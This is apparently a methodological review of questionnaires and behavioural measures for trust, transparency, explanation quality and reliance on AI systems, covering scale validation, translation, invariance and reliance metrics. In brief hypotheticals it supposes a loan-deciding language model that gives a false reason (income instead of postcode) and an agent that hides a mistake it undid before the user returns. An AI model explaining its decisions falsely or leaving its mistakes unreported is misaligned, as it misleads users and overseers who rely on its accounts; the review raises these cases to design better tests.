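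For studies of robots, *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) presents a 26-item scale and tests it by varying how explainable, legible and predictable a robot's behaviour is. Each of the three changes affected the average score. The scale has more than four times as many items as SIPA, so it is harder to repeat during a study.

### Rating the explanations

*Metrics for Explainable AI* introduced both the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and the TAI. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as how far users *feel* they understand the system, so they don't present the scale as a test of understanding. They drew the items from research on what people value in an explanation, such as enough detail, completeness and usefulness.

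*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used eight items, rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", while *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) describes a version with seven. Three of the eight show what people have to judge:

- The explanations of how the trained model works appear complete to me.
- The explanations show me how accurate the model is.
- The explanations allow me to judge when I should and should not trust it.

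Users can't easily judge whether an explanation is complete, because they can't see what it leaves out. If the bank's system also used the applicant's postcode, "income too low" could still seem complete. The third item is about an ability, which researchers could test by showing people good and bad answers from the AI and asking which they would trust.

The scale also can't show whether explanations are better than none, because people who get no explanations have nothing to rate. Schrills and Franke give this as a reason for developing SIPA, which people can answer whether or not they got explanations.

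The System Causability Scale is a questionnaire for quickly evaluating an explanation or the interface that presents it. Holzinger and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019), inspired by the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire on how easy a product is to use. "Causability" is their term for how well an explanation helps a person understand causes. People rate ten statements, such as "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality" and "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations", on a five-point scale.

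Other items are less closely related to understanding. One is about whether the explanations arrived in a timely and efficient manner, so a fast explanation can raise the score even if it is useless. Another is about whether people needed more references, such as medical guidelines. *APOLLO* (2024) kept that example in a study of GPT-generated warnings about phishing emails, where medical guidelines are irrelevant.

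There is little evidence that the scale is valid. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) reports that it was validated only in one small pilot study in medicine, and *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) criticises it for putting brevity ahead of validity. Researchers removed item 8 from the Italian version, described in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), because experts rated it so poorly. In that item, people judge whether *most people* would quickly learn to understand the explanations, which few users can know.

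### Feeling able to predict an AI, and being able to

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, directly compared how well people feel they understand a system with how well they understand it when tested. They developed a six-item questionnaire on how well people feel they can predict a system, with items such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior". They then gave it to 200 people who had studied a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative.

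The program adds up scores for individual words, so it makes mistakes such as labelling "I don't like it!" as positive and "Not bad!" as negative. Participants saw 20 labelled examples, half of them wrong, and then predicted how the program would label 20 new sentences. Afterwards, they filled in the new questionnaire, SIPA and a trust scale.

The program also mislabels half of the new sentences, so someone who ignored the examples and went by what each sentence meant would predict only 50% of the program's labels correctly, no better than chance.

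Eight groups of 25 people took part. Six groups used the normal program and saw either no explanation, a heat map that highlighted the most influential words, or a bar chart with the same information. Half of these six groups could also try out their own sentences. The last two groups saw no explanations and used versions of the program that added medium or high random noise to the word scores.

| Change | Felt predictability | Correct predictions | Trust |
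|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map instead of bar chart | Higher | No clear change | Lower |
| Random noise | No clear change | Lower | No clear change |

The published estimates imply that medium noise reduced correct predictions by about 15 percentage points and high noise by about 17. Across all participants, how predictable the program felt was almost unrelated to how many labels people predicted correctly (correlation of 0.05).

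People didn't feel less able to predict the noisy program, even though they made fewer correct predictions. This drop doesn't mean that they understood the program less well, because nobody can predict random changes. They may have had little chance to notice the noise, since only a few of the 20 examples were repeated.

In an earlier study with 200 other people, a made-up system sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Those participants did notice, rating a consistent system about two points higher on the seven-point scale than a highly random one. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people have no opinion on which class a red circle belongs to, so they have to look for a pattern. With restaurant reviews, they can rely on their own reading of the sentence and mistake it for knowledge of the program. This would be an example of the illusion of explanatory depth, where people think they understand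 something better than they do.

The results for explanations are less certain. Heat maps may have helped a little, with an estimated benefit of about 5 percentage points over no explanation, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 11 points. The comparison of felt predictability adjusts for trust and SIPA scores, which the explanations may have changed, so it doesn't directly show how much the heat maps changed that feeling.

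Schuff and colleagues argue that their questionnaire predicts correct answers while SIPA does not. This holds in a statistical model that includes both scales, trust and several other factors, but scores on the two scales correlated at 0.86, so the model can hardly separate their effects. When the model leaves out SIPA, trust and the other factors, the link between the new questionnaire and correct answers practically disappears, so the questionnaire can't replace a test either.

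Schuff and colleagues also review a 2020 study by Hase and Bansal, who similarly found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how well they could anticipate a model's behaviour. In a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues, students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less, perhaps because the work was harder. An AI explanation that makes people think could likewise get lower ratings while teaching them more.

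### Why chatbots make the problem worse

These results come from a program far simpler than a modern chatbot, and Schuff and colleagues warn that the effects may differ in size for other systems. They chose it because they could be sure its explanations were true, meaning that the highlighted words were exactly the ones that decided the label.

A language model's explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Suppose the bank's AI is a language model that refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but writes a clear, friendly paragraph giving income as the reason. The applicant could rate that paragraph highly on all three questionnaires and still wrongly expect a higher salary to get them the loan.

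To find out whether applicants understand the system, researchers have to compare what applicants expect it to do with what it does. A reading quiz wouldn't reveal a misunderstanding of the system, because applicants could understand the paragraph and answer every question about it correctly.

### What a high score shows, and what to test

A high SIPA score means that users felt they could see, understand and predict how the system worked, while a high score on either of the other two scales means that they liked the explanations. None of these scores shows that the system is open about how it works, or that users understood it. Schrills distinguishes felt awareness from actual awareness and sees a particular risk when the two differ, because people act on what they think they know.

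The most useful companion to any of these questionnaires is a prediction test, in which people say what the system will do in new cases before they see the result. Schrills and Franke used one in their study of automated insulin delivery, where people with type 1 diabetes predicted the doses that a simulated system would calculate. For the loan system, researchers could match a question to each facet of SIPA:

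| SIPA facet | Matching test |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Which of these ten details about the applicant did the system use? |
| Understandability | Which single change would have reversed the decision? |
| Predictability | Will the system approve this new applicant? |

*Alterfactual Explanations* combines the first and third kinds of question with the satisfaction scale. Participants predicted an AI's decisions about documents, then rated the relevance of each feature, such as the colour of the parchment or the number of words. The second kind is especially valuable for a language model because it can expose a false explanation. Researchers can raise the applicant's income, run the system again, and see whether the decision changes as people expected.

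About half of the test cases should be ones where the system does something a sensible person wouldn't expect, because otherwise people can do well through common sense alone. A comparison group that has never seen the system would show how well people do with only common sense. If the system's answers vary, researchers should also run each case several times. When an AI approves the same applicant in only 80% of runs, even someone who understands it perfectly will be wrong about a fifth of the time.

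People can predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request, ask a question or get the answer wrong, although nobody can predict its exact words. For an assistant at work, predicting mistakes probably matters most, because users need to know which answers to check.

It also helps to ask people how sure they are of each prediction. A SIPA average of 5 out of 6 and a test result of 60% are on different scales, so researchers can't use them to calculate how overconfident people are. If people are 90% sure on average and right 60% of the time, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points.

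## What happens when a scale is reworded, translated or moved to a new system?

The evidence for a scale comes from a particular group of people answering specific wording about one system, and later researchers often change all three. According to Scharowski and colleagues, Vereschak and colleagues estimated in 2021 that more than half of publications alter the items of validated trust questionnaires, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". *ContextBuddy* makes a similar change. Few teams test the altered version.

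Rewording a scale can make its items clearer. Someone who has just used a chatbot on a bank's website may wonder whether "the system" means the chatbot, the website or the bank's computers, and naming the chatbot removes the doubt. But new wording can also change how readily people agree with an item, or what they take it to mean.

### Four borrowed questionnaires in one study

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), Mao, Shi and colleagues showed 270 US Reddit users a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant displayed either one function (a summary) or three (topic tags, a summary and a fact-check), with or without a short reason for its output. Participants then rated the assistant on six qualities, using items from four earlier sources.

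| What people rated | Where the items came from | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|
| Multifunctionality | Research on smartphones | The product |
| Intelligence | A questionnaire for robots | The product |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming like a person) | Research on brands | The product, some wording, and seven response options instead of nine |
| Ability, integrity and benevolence | Research on shopping recommendation software | The product and the task, which became helping with a Reddit post |

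Mao and colleagues then checked whether the altered items still formed six separate factors, and they did (CFI = 0.968, RMSEA = 0.056, SRMR = 0.043). Every alpha was at least 0.87. Most studies of trust in AI report less evidence than this.

The check is good enough for the study's main purpose, comparing versions of the assistant, because everyone rated the same words. Displaying three functions made the assistant seem more multifunctional, and the rewording is no reason to doubt that finding.

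Comparing these scores with earlier ones is much riskier. Anthropomorphism averaged 2.61 on the seven-point scale. Stretched to nine points, this becomes:

**1 + (2.61 − 1) × 8/6 = 3.15**

But that calculation assumes people would spread their answers over nine options in the same proportions, and only a test with both versions could show whether they do.

A reworded scale can also fit well even though the meaning of an item has changed. One of the items is "The AI assistant has its own intentions". This is a figure of speech when people say it about a brand, but some may mean it literally about an AI assistant. The item could correlate equally well with the other items in both cases.

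*The persuasive power of large language models* also checked an altered scale. Its 11 trust items contain product names, as in "DiscoveryAI is likely reliable". The researchers compared three-factor and two-factor models and kept the one with two. They also found that two benevolence items, which described the AI's concern for people in nearly the same words, overlapped more than their shared factor could explain.

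The most serious problems arise when the wording changes between two measurements that a study compares. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people rated their trust in AI in general on a slightly modified questionnaire before using a chatbot, then rated their trust in that chatbot on the original questionnaire. The second ratings were 0.28 points higher on average, which the researchers interpret as trust gained through the interaction. However, people may trust a particular chatbot in a university study more than AI in general even before using it. To measure a gain, researchers would need to ask the same questions about the same chatbot both times, perhaps with a short demonstration before the first rating.

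### Does it matter what the system is called?

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested how much a label alone changes people's ratings. In their first experiment, each of 397 people rated one of ten terms, such as "robot" or "machine learning", with no description of an actual system. The term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed and 18% of the variation in how competent it seemed. "Computer program" seemed more familiar than "artificial intelligence", while "decision support system" seemed less competent. Since the TIAS includes an item on familiarity, replacing "the system" with another term could change answers to that item in particular.

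In the second experiment, 622 people each read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one story, a system or a manager assigned Chris to check part of a machine in a factory. In the other, the system or manager used recordings to evaluate Chris's work at a call centre. Each story referred to the decision-maker either by one of six technical terms or as "a manager". People then rated their trust on a single item from 1 to 7.

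Across the six technical terms, average trust ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 for evaluating Chris and from 4.60 to 5.28 for assigning work. These ranges somewhat exaggerate the effect of the label, because with about 45 people per label and task, chance alone could easily spread six averages across half a point. The wider range is harder to explain by chance, and Langer and colleagues found significant effects. People trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" most for evaluating Chris and least for assigning work, so researchers can't correct for labels by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each one.

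The story about assigning work repeated part of an earlier study by Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between a human manager and an "algorithm". Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference for "computer program" and "robot", but people trusted the system significantly less than the manager when it was described with any of the other four terms, including "algorithm". Langer and colleagues conclude that the choice of term could decide whether a study confirms an earlier one. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the two studies got different results for "algorithm". That difference must have come from something other than the term, possibly chance.

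Labels such as "AI" had no clear effect on a seven-item scale of how fair the procedure was. Langer and colleagues suggest that such effects may cancel out over several items. This can happen only if a label raises some ratings and lowers others. If "AI" makes people warier in general, it will lower the ratings on every item, and averaging them won't reduce the effect.

These results predate ChatGPT, and participants knew little about the systems apart from their names. A label probably matters less to someone who has worked with an assistant for an hour. The term "artificial intelligence" also likely seems more familiar now than it did in 2021.

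### When can researchers compare two groups?

A scale has measurement invariance if it works in the same way in different groups, languages or systems. Researchers test this with the factor model, in which a person's expected rating of an item is its intercept plus its loading times the person's trust. They require more and more of the model to match across groups:

| Step | What must be the same | What researchers can then compare |
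|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | Which items belong to which factor | Whether the scale has the same structure in both groups |
| Metric invariance | The loadings as well | How strongly trust is related to other things, such as frequency of use |
| Scalar invariance | The intercepts as well | Average levels of trust |

At each step, researchers check how much worse the model fits than at the step before. Sun and colleagues used a common rule that a step passes if the CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

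An item's loading determines how far its rating moves when trust changes. If the loading is 0.8 rating points in one group and 0.4 in another, the same rise in trust raises the rating twice as much in the first group.

Intercepts matter because they set the starting point. Suppose a six-item trust scale exists in two languages, and the translator chose milder words for three of the items. People who read the translation agree with those three more readily, so their intercepts are 0.5 points higher. Even if both groups trust the AI equally, their average scores differ:

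**(3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 0.25**

If scores typically vary by about one point from person to person, a study with 500 people in each group would find a quarter-point difference in scores highly significant, although the groups do not differ in trust. Adding more people would make the difference look even more certain.

When only some intercepts differ, researchers can let those vary between the groups and use the remaining items to compare levels of trust. This approach, called partial invariance, relies on most items being comparable. In the example, if all six items have the same loading, the data can't show which three the translation changed. The translation may have made three items easier to agree with, but the ratings would be the same if its readers trust the AI more and the other three items became harder to agree with.

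An invariance test can also miss a bias that affects every item, because it detects only items that are out of line with the rest of the scale. If people in one country tend to agree with every statement, all their ratings rise together, and this appears in the model as higher trust.

### Trust in China and the United States

Sun and colleagues tested the HAITS, their scale for trust in generative AI, with 700 people in China and 726 in the United States. The factors and loadings were comparable in the two countries, but the intercepts were only partly comparable, so the team had to let some of them differ. The scale passed every step of the comparison between men and women.

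Researchers can therefore use the HAITS to test whether trust is more strongly related to use in one country than in the other. They shouldn't compare plain average scores between the two countries, or use the same cut-off for "high trust" in both. They could compare the factor model's estimates of trust after adjusting for the items that differ. Sun and colleagues conclude that the scale is invariant across cultures, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

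The paper also compares how often people in each country belong to the six trust profiles. A Chinese and an American user with the same trust could be placed in different profiles unless the subscale scores behind the profiles account for the differing intercepts. The paper also describes Americans as less likely to be Low-Risk Trusters (odds ratio 0.49) and less likely to be Uncertain Distrusters (odds ratio 5.11). One ratio is below 1 and the other is above 1, so at least one description must be wrong.

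Even with perfect invariance, a real difference in trust between the Chinese and American participants could be due to age or to the way each panel recruits people. The two groups came from different online panels. The Chinese group was about ten years younger on average, and 68% of them were women, compared with 52% of the Americans.

### What back-translation can catch

Attig and colleagues translated their German collaboration scales, the PCS and TPS, into English in five steps:

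1. The team wrote a first English translation.
2. Two bilingual speakers each translated the items independently.
3. The team combined these into one version.
4. A third bilingual speaker translated that version back into German without seeing the original.
5. The first author compared the two German texts.

The comparison revealed seven discrepancies across the 24 items then in the two scales. The team revised the English wording with the third speaker. Without the fourth step, the team might have missed these discrepancies.

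But back-translation only checks the wording of a scale, not how people answer it. A translation can come back word for word and still sound stiffer or stronger than the original. Sun and colleagues also had their items translated forwards and backwards, and interviews and pretests found no ambiguous questions, yet some intercepts differed between China and the United States.

Some words have no exact equivalent in another language. The German "Vertrauen" can mean either trust or confidence, so a careless translation of the S-TIAS could turn two of its three items, "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "I can trust the AI assistant", into nearly the same sentence. People would then give the two items almost identical ratings, which would probably raise alpha. A researcher might welcome the higher value, although the scale would now contain only two different questions.

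After settling the wording, researchers still need to collect ratings in the new language to see whether the original factors appear. To compare averages between languages, they also need to run the invariance test.

### When the model changes under the same name

Companies can replace the model behind an AI assistant without changing the assistant's name or appearance. A week later, someone who has used the assistant for two years may truthfully agree with "I am familiar with the system" even though they hardly know the new model. A researcher studying the model could misread this answer, which is about the product.

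"Predictable" has a similar problem, because users with the same experience may be thinking of different periods. One may call the assistant predictable because it gives similar answers to similar questions today, while another may disagree because last month's update changed how it writes. Adding "during today's session" or "over the past month" to the item would make the answers easier to interpret.

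It also helps to score qualities such as familiarity separately from trust. Hegemann and colleagues compared their own scale with a trust questionnaire that treats familiarity, predictability and trust as separate factors. If an update made an assistant unfamiliar but no less trusted, separate scores could show this, whereas a single TIAS score would mix the two.

An AI assistant may be updated during a study that lasts several weeks. Researchers should at least record which model each person used and when. If they know about the change in advance, they can collect ratings just before and just after it. Mao and colleagues avoided the problem by preparing every output beforehand, so that everyone in the same condition saw identical text. As a result, people could only look at the assistant and had little chance to test it.

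People's standards may shift even when the wording stays the same, so an answer that seemed impressive in 2023 may seem ordinary now. If average ratings of "The AI is reliable" stay at 5 for three years, the systems may not have improved, or they may have improved while people came to expect more of them. Researchers could check by having new participants rate the old outputs. If the new ratings are lower than the original ones, expectations have probably risen.

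### Agents that work for hours

Many items suit an AI that gives one answer at a time. They fit less well when someone gives an agent a long job, such as reorganising a company's customer records, and returns three hours later.

| Item | After a single answer | After three hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI is efficient in that it works very quickly" (HAITS) | The user saw how long it took | Speed may matter less than care |
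| "I can trust the information presented to me by AI" (HAITS) | Covers most of what the AI did | Leaves out changes to files and records |
| The agent tried to solve problems that arose (PCS) | The user probably noticed the problem | Problems may have come and gone unseen |

Two questionnaires from 2026 have wording that fits agents somewhat better. People who fill in the PCS rate "the agent", including whether it kept them informed and whether they could influence how it proceeded. Both questions matter a lot when an AI works alone. Hegemann and colleagues' scale for value alignment has a blank for the name of the system or agent. In one version of their test, an AI travel agent told to plan a budget trip to London chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget.

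That mistake is realistic but obvious. Neither team tested its scale on a job where the agent made dozens of decisions the user couldn't see. The PCS also fitted worst for the chatbot that added sources without being asked, so it may fit even less well for agents that take more initiative.

Attig and colleagues distinguish how closely a person and an AI work together within one task from how far their cooperation continues over many tasks. By that distinction, a user who only writes one instruction and reads one report has worked loosely with the AI, however many hours the agent spent. The TPS needs real contributions from both sides, so it would be a poor choice for such a job, but researchers can still use the PCS.

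Attig and colleagues advise giving the scales after each episode of cooperation, because people who rate several episodes at once may merge them into one judgement. For an agent, researchers first have to decide what counts as an episode. Suppose the agent sorts the records well for an hour, deletes a column by mistake, and restores it before the user returns. A rating at the end may reflect only the final result. Researchers could pause the job at fixed points and show the user a log before each rating. This would give users something to judge, but would also make them supervise the agent more closely than they normally would.

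Existing trust items also leave out some things users may want to know about an agent, such as whether it will stay within its permissions, stop when told to, and report its mistakes. Someone could find an agent highly reliable and still not trust it with the company's password. Rewording an item like "The AI is reliable" won't capture this difference, so researchers would need new items.

### Which changes need a new validation?

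A changed scale needs either a check or a new validation, depending mainly on whether people still have to make the same judgement. In a check, researchers use data that the study collects anyway to test whether the published factor structure fits the new answers and to estimate reliability again. A new validation repeats most of the work of building a scale, from expert review to comparisons with other measures.

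| Change | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "The system" becomes "the AI assistant", for a similar product | A check |
| A different number of response options | A check, and no comparison of raw averages with earlier studies |
| Fewer items | A check, and a look at which parts of the definition have gone |
| A new language | Back-translation and a check, plus an invariance test before comparing averages |
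| The same items for a very different kind of system | A pilot study and a check, then a test with a good and a bad version of the system |
| "This assistant" becomes "AI in general" | A new validation |
| New items, such as ones on an agent's permissions | A new validation |

For a pilot study, Attig and colleagues suggest asking a small group to rate from 1 to 10 how confident they are in each answer. Low or widely varying confidence suggests that an item doesn't suit the system. Attig and colleagues recommend considering removing such items, though each removal makes the scores harder to compare with those from other studies.

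A simple experiment can show whether new wording raises or lowers scores, which a factor analysis can't. Researchers randomly assign half the participants to rate a system with the original items and half to rate the same system with the new ones. Because the groups are random, they should trust the system about equally, so any clear difference in their average scores comes from the wording. To have a good chance of detecting the quarter-point difference in the example above, researchers would need about 250 people per version.

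Many studies of AI assistants are far too small for any of this. A factor analysis would be meaningless with 13 participants, as in *ContextBuddy*. A small study is better off using wording that others have already tested on a similar product. For example, McGrath and colleagues tested the S-TIAS with "the AI assistant" in every item, so a study of an AI assistant can use its three items unchanged.

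## Do the scores differ from one another and predict what people do?

Suppose someone likes an assistant's friendly tone and, at the end of a study, gives it high ratings for trust, cooperation, transparency and satisfaction. The researchers could report four good results when all four ratings reflect only that the person liked the tone. They also wouldn't know from the ratings whether the person had followed the assistant's advice, or whether following it was wise.

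### Four qualities or one general impression?

Scores can rise and fall together because of how researchers collect them. This shared-method variance arises when, for example, the same person fills in several questionnaires in one sitting using the same response options. If a habit of choosing high numbers accounts for 20% of the variation in each of two scores, the scores will correlate at 0.20 even if the things they are meant to measure are unrelated.

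Sun and colleagues found that scores on the HAITS, their trust scale for generative AI, correlated at 0.59 with how important people said generative AI was to them and at 0.44 with how often they said they used it. They take this as evidence that the scale can predict actual engagement. Usage logs would be better evidence, because all the answers came from the same survey.

The halo effect is a more specific problem, in which an overall impression of something affects ratings of its separate qualities. In a pilot study by Heron and Lau (2026), *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, people solved puzzles with a talking robot that either encouraged them and offered help or mostly just answered questions. Among the 24 people whose conversations worked properly, the average reliability rating was 65 out of 100 for the encouraging robot and 40 for the other one. People's accuracy on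 the puzzles hardly differed (66% and 60%).

This looks like a halo effect, but the encouraging robot may have been rated higher partly because it gave helpful guidance more often. The researchers coded the transcripts and found helpful guidance in 84% of its turns, compared with 68% of the other robot's.

There is also evidence that people distinguish between the things they rate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge an AI's answers using different kinds of supporting information. Participants then rated their trust in both the AI and the supporting information on the three-item S-TIAS. Those who read an AI-written explanation trusted the AI more than those who read the original article (5.4 and 4.1 out of 7), but both groups trusted their supporting information equally (5.7). If a generally favourable impression had caused the higher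 trust in the AI, it should have raised trust in the supporting information too.

### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

Researchers often test whether two scales measure different constructs with the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2015) proposed in *A New Criterion for Assessing Discriminant Validity in Variance-Based Structural Equation Modeling*. It compares correlations between items from different scales with correlations between items from the same scale:

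**HTMT = average correlation between the scales / √(average correlation within scale A × average correlation within scale B)**

Suppose a study has two trust items that correlate at 0.80 and two satisfaction items that correlate at 0.70. The four correlations between the trust items and the satisfaction items are 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65, which average 0.60.

**HTMT = 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.80**

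If all four items measured the same thing, items from different scales would correlate about as strongly as items from the same scale, so the ratio would be close to 1. The ratio estimates how strongly the constructs correlate after correcting for random error in the items. Researchers usually want it below 0.85 or, by a more lenient standard, below 0.90.

*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), about AI translation, and *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), about emotional support from chatbots, report ratios close to these limits. The table compares them with studies from earlier sections. The value for the TAIGHA, the scale for trust in AI health advice, is calculated from its published correlations.

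| Pair of constructs | Source | HTMT |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming like a person, and trust | *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* | 0.87 |
| Trust and distrust in health advice | Kopka and colleagues | about 0.85 |
| Trust, and privacy and security | *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* | 0.82 |
| Acting on the user's values, and reliability | Hegemann and colleagues | 0.76 |
| Ability and integrity | Mao and colleagues | 0.68 |
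| Affective trust and competence trust | Sun and colleagues | 0.56 |
| Acting on the user's values, and enjoying technology | Hegemann and colleagues | 0.19 |

These scores reflect more than one general impression, since a ratio of 0.56 is low enough that people can find an AI competent without feeling close to it. But some pairs are hard to separate. In the translation study, trust and seeming like a person had a ratio of 0.87, which means that they share about three-quarters of their variation. The two are not identical, though, because a model that treated them as perfectly correlated fitted significantly worse.

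Mao and colleagues also measured whether an AI seemed like a person, and found ratios of only 0.25 to 0.49 between that measure and their three trust-related qualities. Results for the same pair of labels can therefore vary widely with the items and the system.

Collaboration and transparency fall in between. Scores on the PCS, which measures how people rate an AI as a partner, correlated at 0.68 with SIPA, the transparency scale, and at 0.74 with perceived competence. If each scale has a reliability of 0.9, the constructs themselves correlate at about 0.76 and 0.82. A study that gave the same people all four kinds of scale would be more informative, particularly about satisfaction, which these comparisons leave out.

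Redundant items make a scale worse but can improve the ratio. If the two trust items in the example were near-duplicates that correlated at 0.95, the ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.74, although trust and satisfaction would be no easier to tell apart. Shared-method variance often raises the ratio, making separate constructs look more alike. The formula also assumes that all items of a scale reflect its construct equally strongly. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) relax this assumption in *HTMT2*, which uses geometric instead of ordinary averages.

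### When the names mislead

The ratio helps detect the jingle fallacy (one name for two things) and the jangle fallacy (two names for one thing). Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared trust scales in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* and found a likely case of the jingle fallacy. A review that pooled results from such scales as "trust" would average two different things.

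AI literacy is another example. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which people rated their own AI literacy and took a test of it. The average correlation between ratings and test scores was 0.055, so people who rated themselves higher scored hardly any better. All three studies came from one research programme, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

Most of the HAITS's "perceived risk" items come from the TIAS's distrust items. If a study using both scales finds that distrust predicts perceived risk, the correlation could come mostly from the statements they share.

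### Counting what people do with advice

Reliance is behaviour, and researchers can count it in several ways. Suppose a person answers 20 yes-or-no questions, sees an AI's answer to each, and then gives a final answer. At first, the person has 12 right answers and the AI has 14. They disagree on ten questions, and the AI is right on six of these and wrong on four. The person switches to the AI's answer on five of the six and three of the four, and keeps every other answer.

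| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI's | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Switching | Disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Over-reliance | Wrong AI answers that the person ends up giving | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Under-reliance | Right AI answers that the person rejects | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers that the person corrects when the AI is right | 5 of 6 (83%) |
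| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers that the person keeps when the AI is wrong | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Agreement is high partly because the person had already given the same answer as the AI on ten of the 18 questions. Switching leaves those questions out but doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. The last two measures show that this person follows the AI almost as readily when it is wrong as when it is right, and finishes with 14 right answers, no more than the AI gets alone.

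*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used measures of this kind. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. In most of the studies, people answered before seeing the advice, which is necessary for measuring whether they switch answers but may make them think harder than they normally would.

These measures also need a right answer for comparison, and many requests to a chatbot don't have one. Even when there is one, researchers may have to work out what the chatbot recommended. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* coded chat transcripts to find ChatGPT's final recommendation, then checked whether each student's answer matched it.

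### Why more trust is not a better result

When trust is calibrated to what a system can do, people trust a better AI more than a worse one and follow good answers more often than bad ones. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* presents a test for decision-makers in organisations that likewise assesses whether their reliance changes with the quality of the advice, rather than how high their trust is.

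Matching the AI's overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and someone accepts 70% of its answers at random. The share of answers they judge correctly is:

**0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%**

They would do better by accepting everything, which would give 70%. To beat that, they have to notice which answers are wrong.

The study by Irons and colleagues shows how a trust score can go up while this ability gets worse. Its 162 participants judged 15 AI answers about three articles on endangered animals. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible false ones. To check the answers, one group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model from 2025. Everyone then filled in the S-TIAS and four of the six NASA-TLX items. The last row of the table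 is calculated from the published averages.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Workload (0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| False answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

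The group that trusted the AI most caught the fewest mistakes. Their overall accuracy was only slightly lower because they also accepted nearly all the true answers. Someone who looked only at trust, workload and speed would have picked the explanations as the best tool. Workload scores were almost the same for the paragraphs and the explanations, but people with the paragraphs caught about twice as many false answers.

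The explanations made the test unusually harsh. The instructions described them as a different AI's check of whether the answer was correct, but the researchers had told the model to justify each answer. A model told to find mistakes might have helped people catch more of them.

### Do people who trust more rely more?

Across all participants in that study, trust in the AI correlated at 0.57 with the share of its answers that people accepted. Part of this correlation arose because the explanations raised both trust and acceptance. The published figures imply a still-substantial correlation of about 0.49 among people with the same kind of supporting information. Trust in the supporting information, rated on the same three items, correlated at only 0.06 with acceptance. Trust ratings can therefore fail to predict behaviour if the items refer to the wrong part of the system.

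People gave these ratings after judging all the answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who had accepted many answers may have concluded that the AI was accurate, in which case reliance would have raised trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) has a better design for testing whether trust predicts reliance. People rate their trust after each decision, and the study tests whether that rating predicts switching to the AI's answer the next time they disagree with it.

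Kopka and colleagues compared several scales as predictors of the same behaviour. Among the 146 people who had first disagreed with the AI's health advice, they correlated scores with whether people switched to it:

| Scale | Correlation with switching |
|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust items | 0.35 |
| TAIGHA distrust items | −0.19 |
| TIAS | 0.24 |
| General propensity to trust technology | 0.07 |

Of the three trust scores, the one written for this decision predicted switching best and the most general one predicted it worst. Kopka and colleagues conclude that a scale made for health advice explains behaviour better than a general trust scale, but the difference between 0.35 and 0.24 could be due to chance (a standard test on the published correlations gives a p-value of about 0.09). The TAIGHA's trust items predicted switching clearly better than its distrust items, which is evidence against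 the idea that distrust predicts behaviour better. In this study too, people filled in the scales after making their final choice. Any switch towards the AI counted as reliance, whether or not the advice was right.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that, among 224 dermatologists, those who trusted the system more were better at adopting its correct advice but worse at rejecting its wrong advice. Both links were weak. The paper reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in these abilities, but its other statistics give about 6% and 4%. The printed percentages appear to be the correlations, 0.24 and −0.21, written as percentages.

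*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in a chatbot, but only trust in its competence predicted reliance, and only just significantly (p = 0.04). The chatbot argued against an expert's decision, and the researchers varied how warm and how personalised it was. In each condition, 38–44% of people went from approving of the decision to rejecting it.

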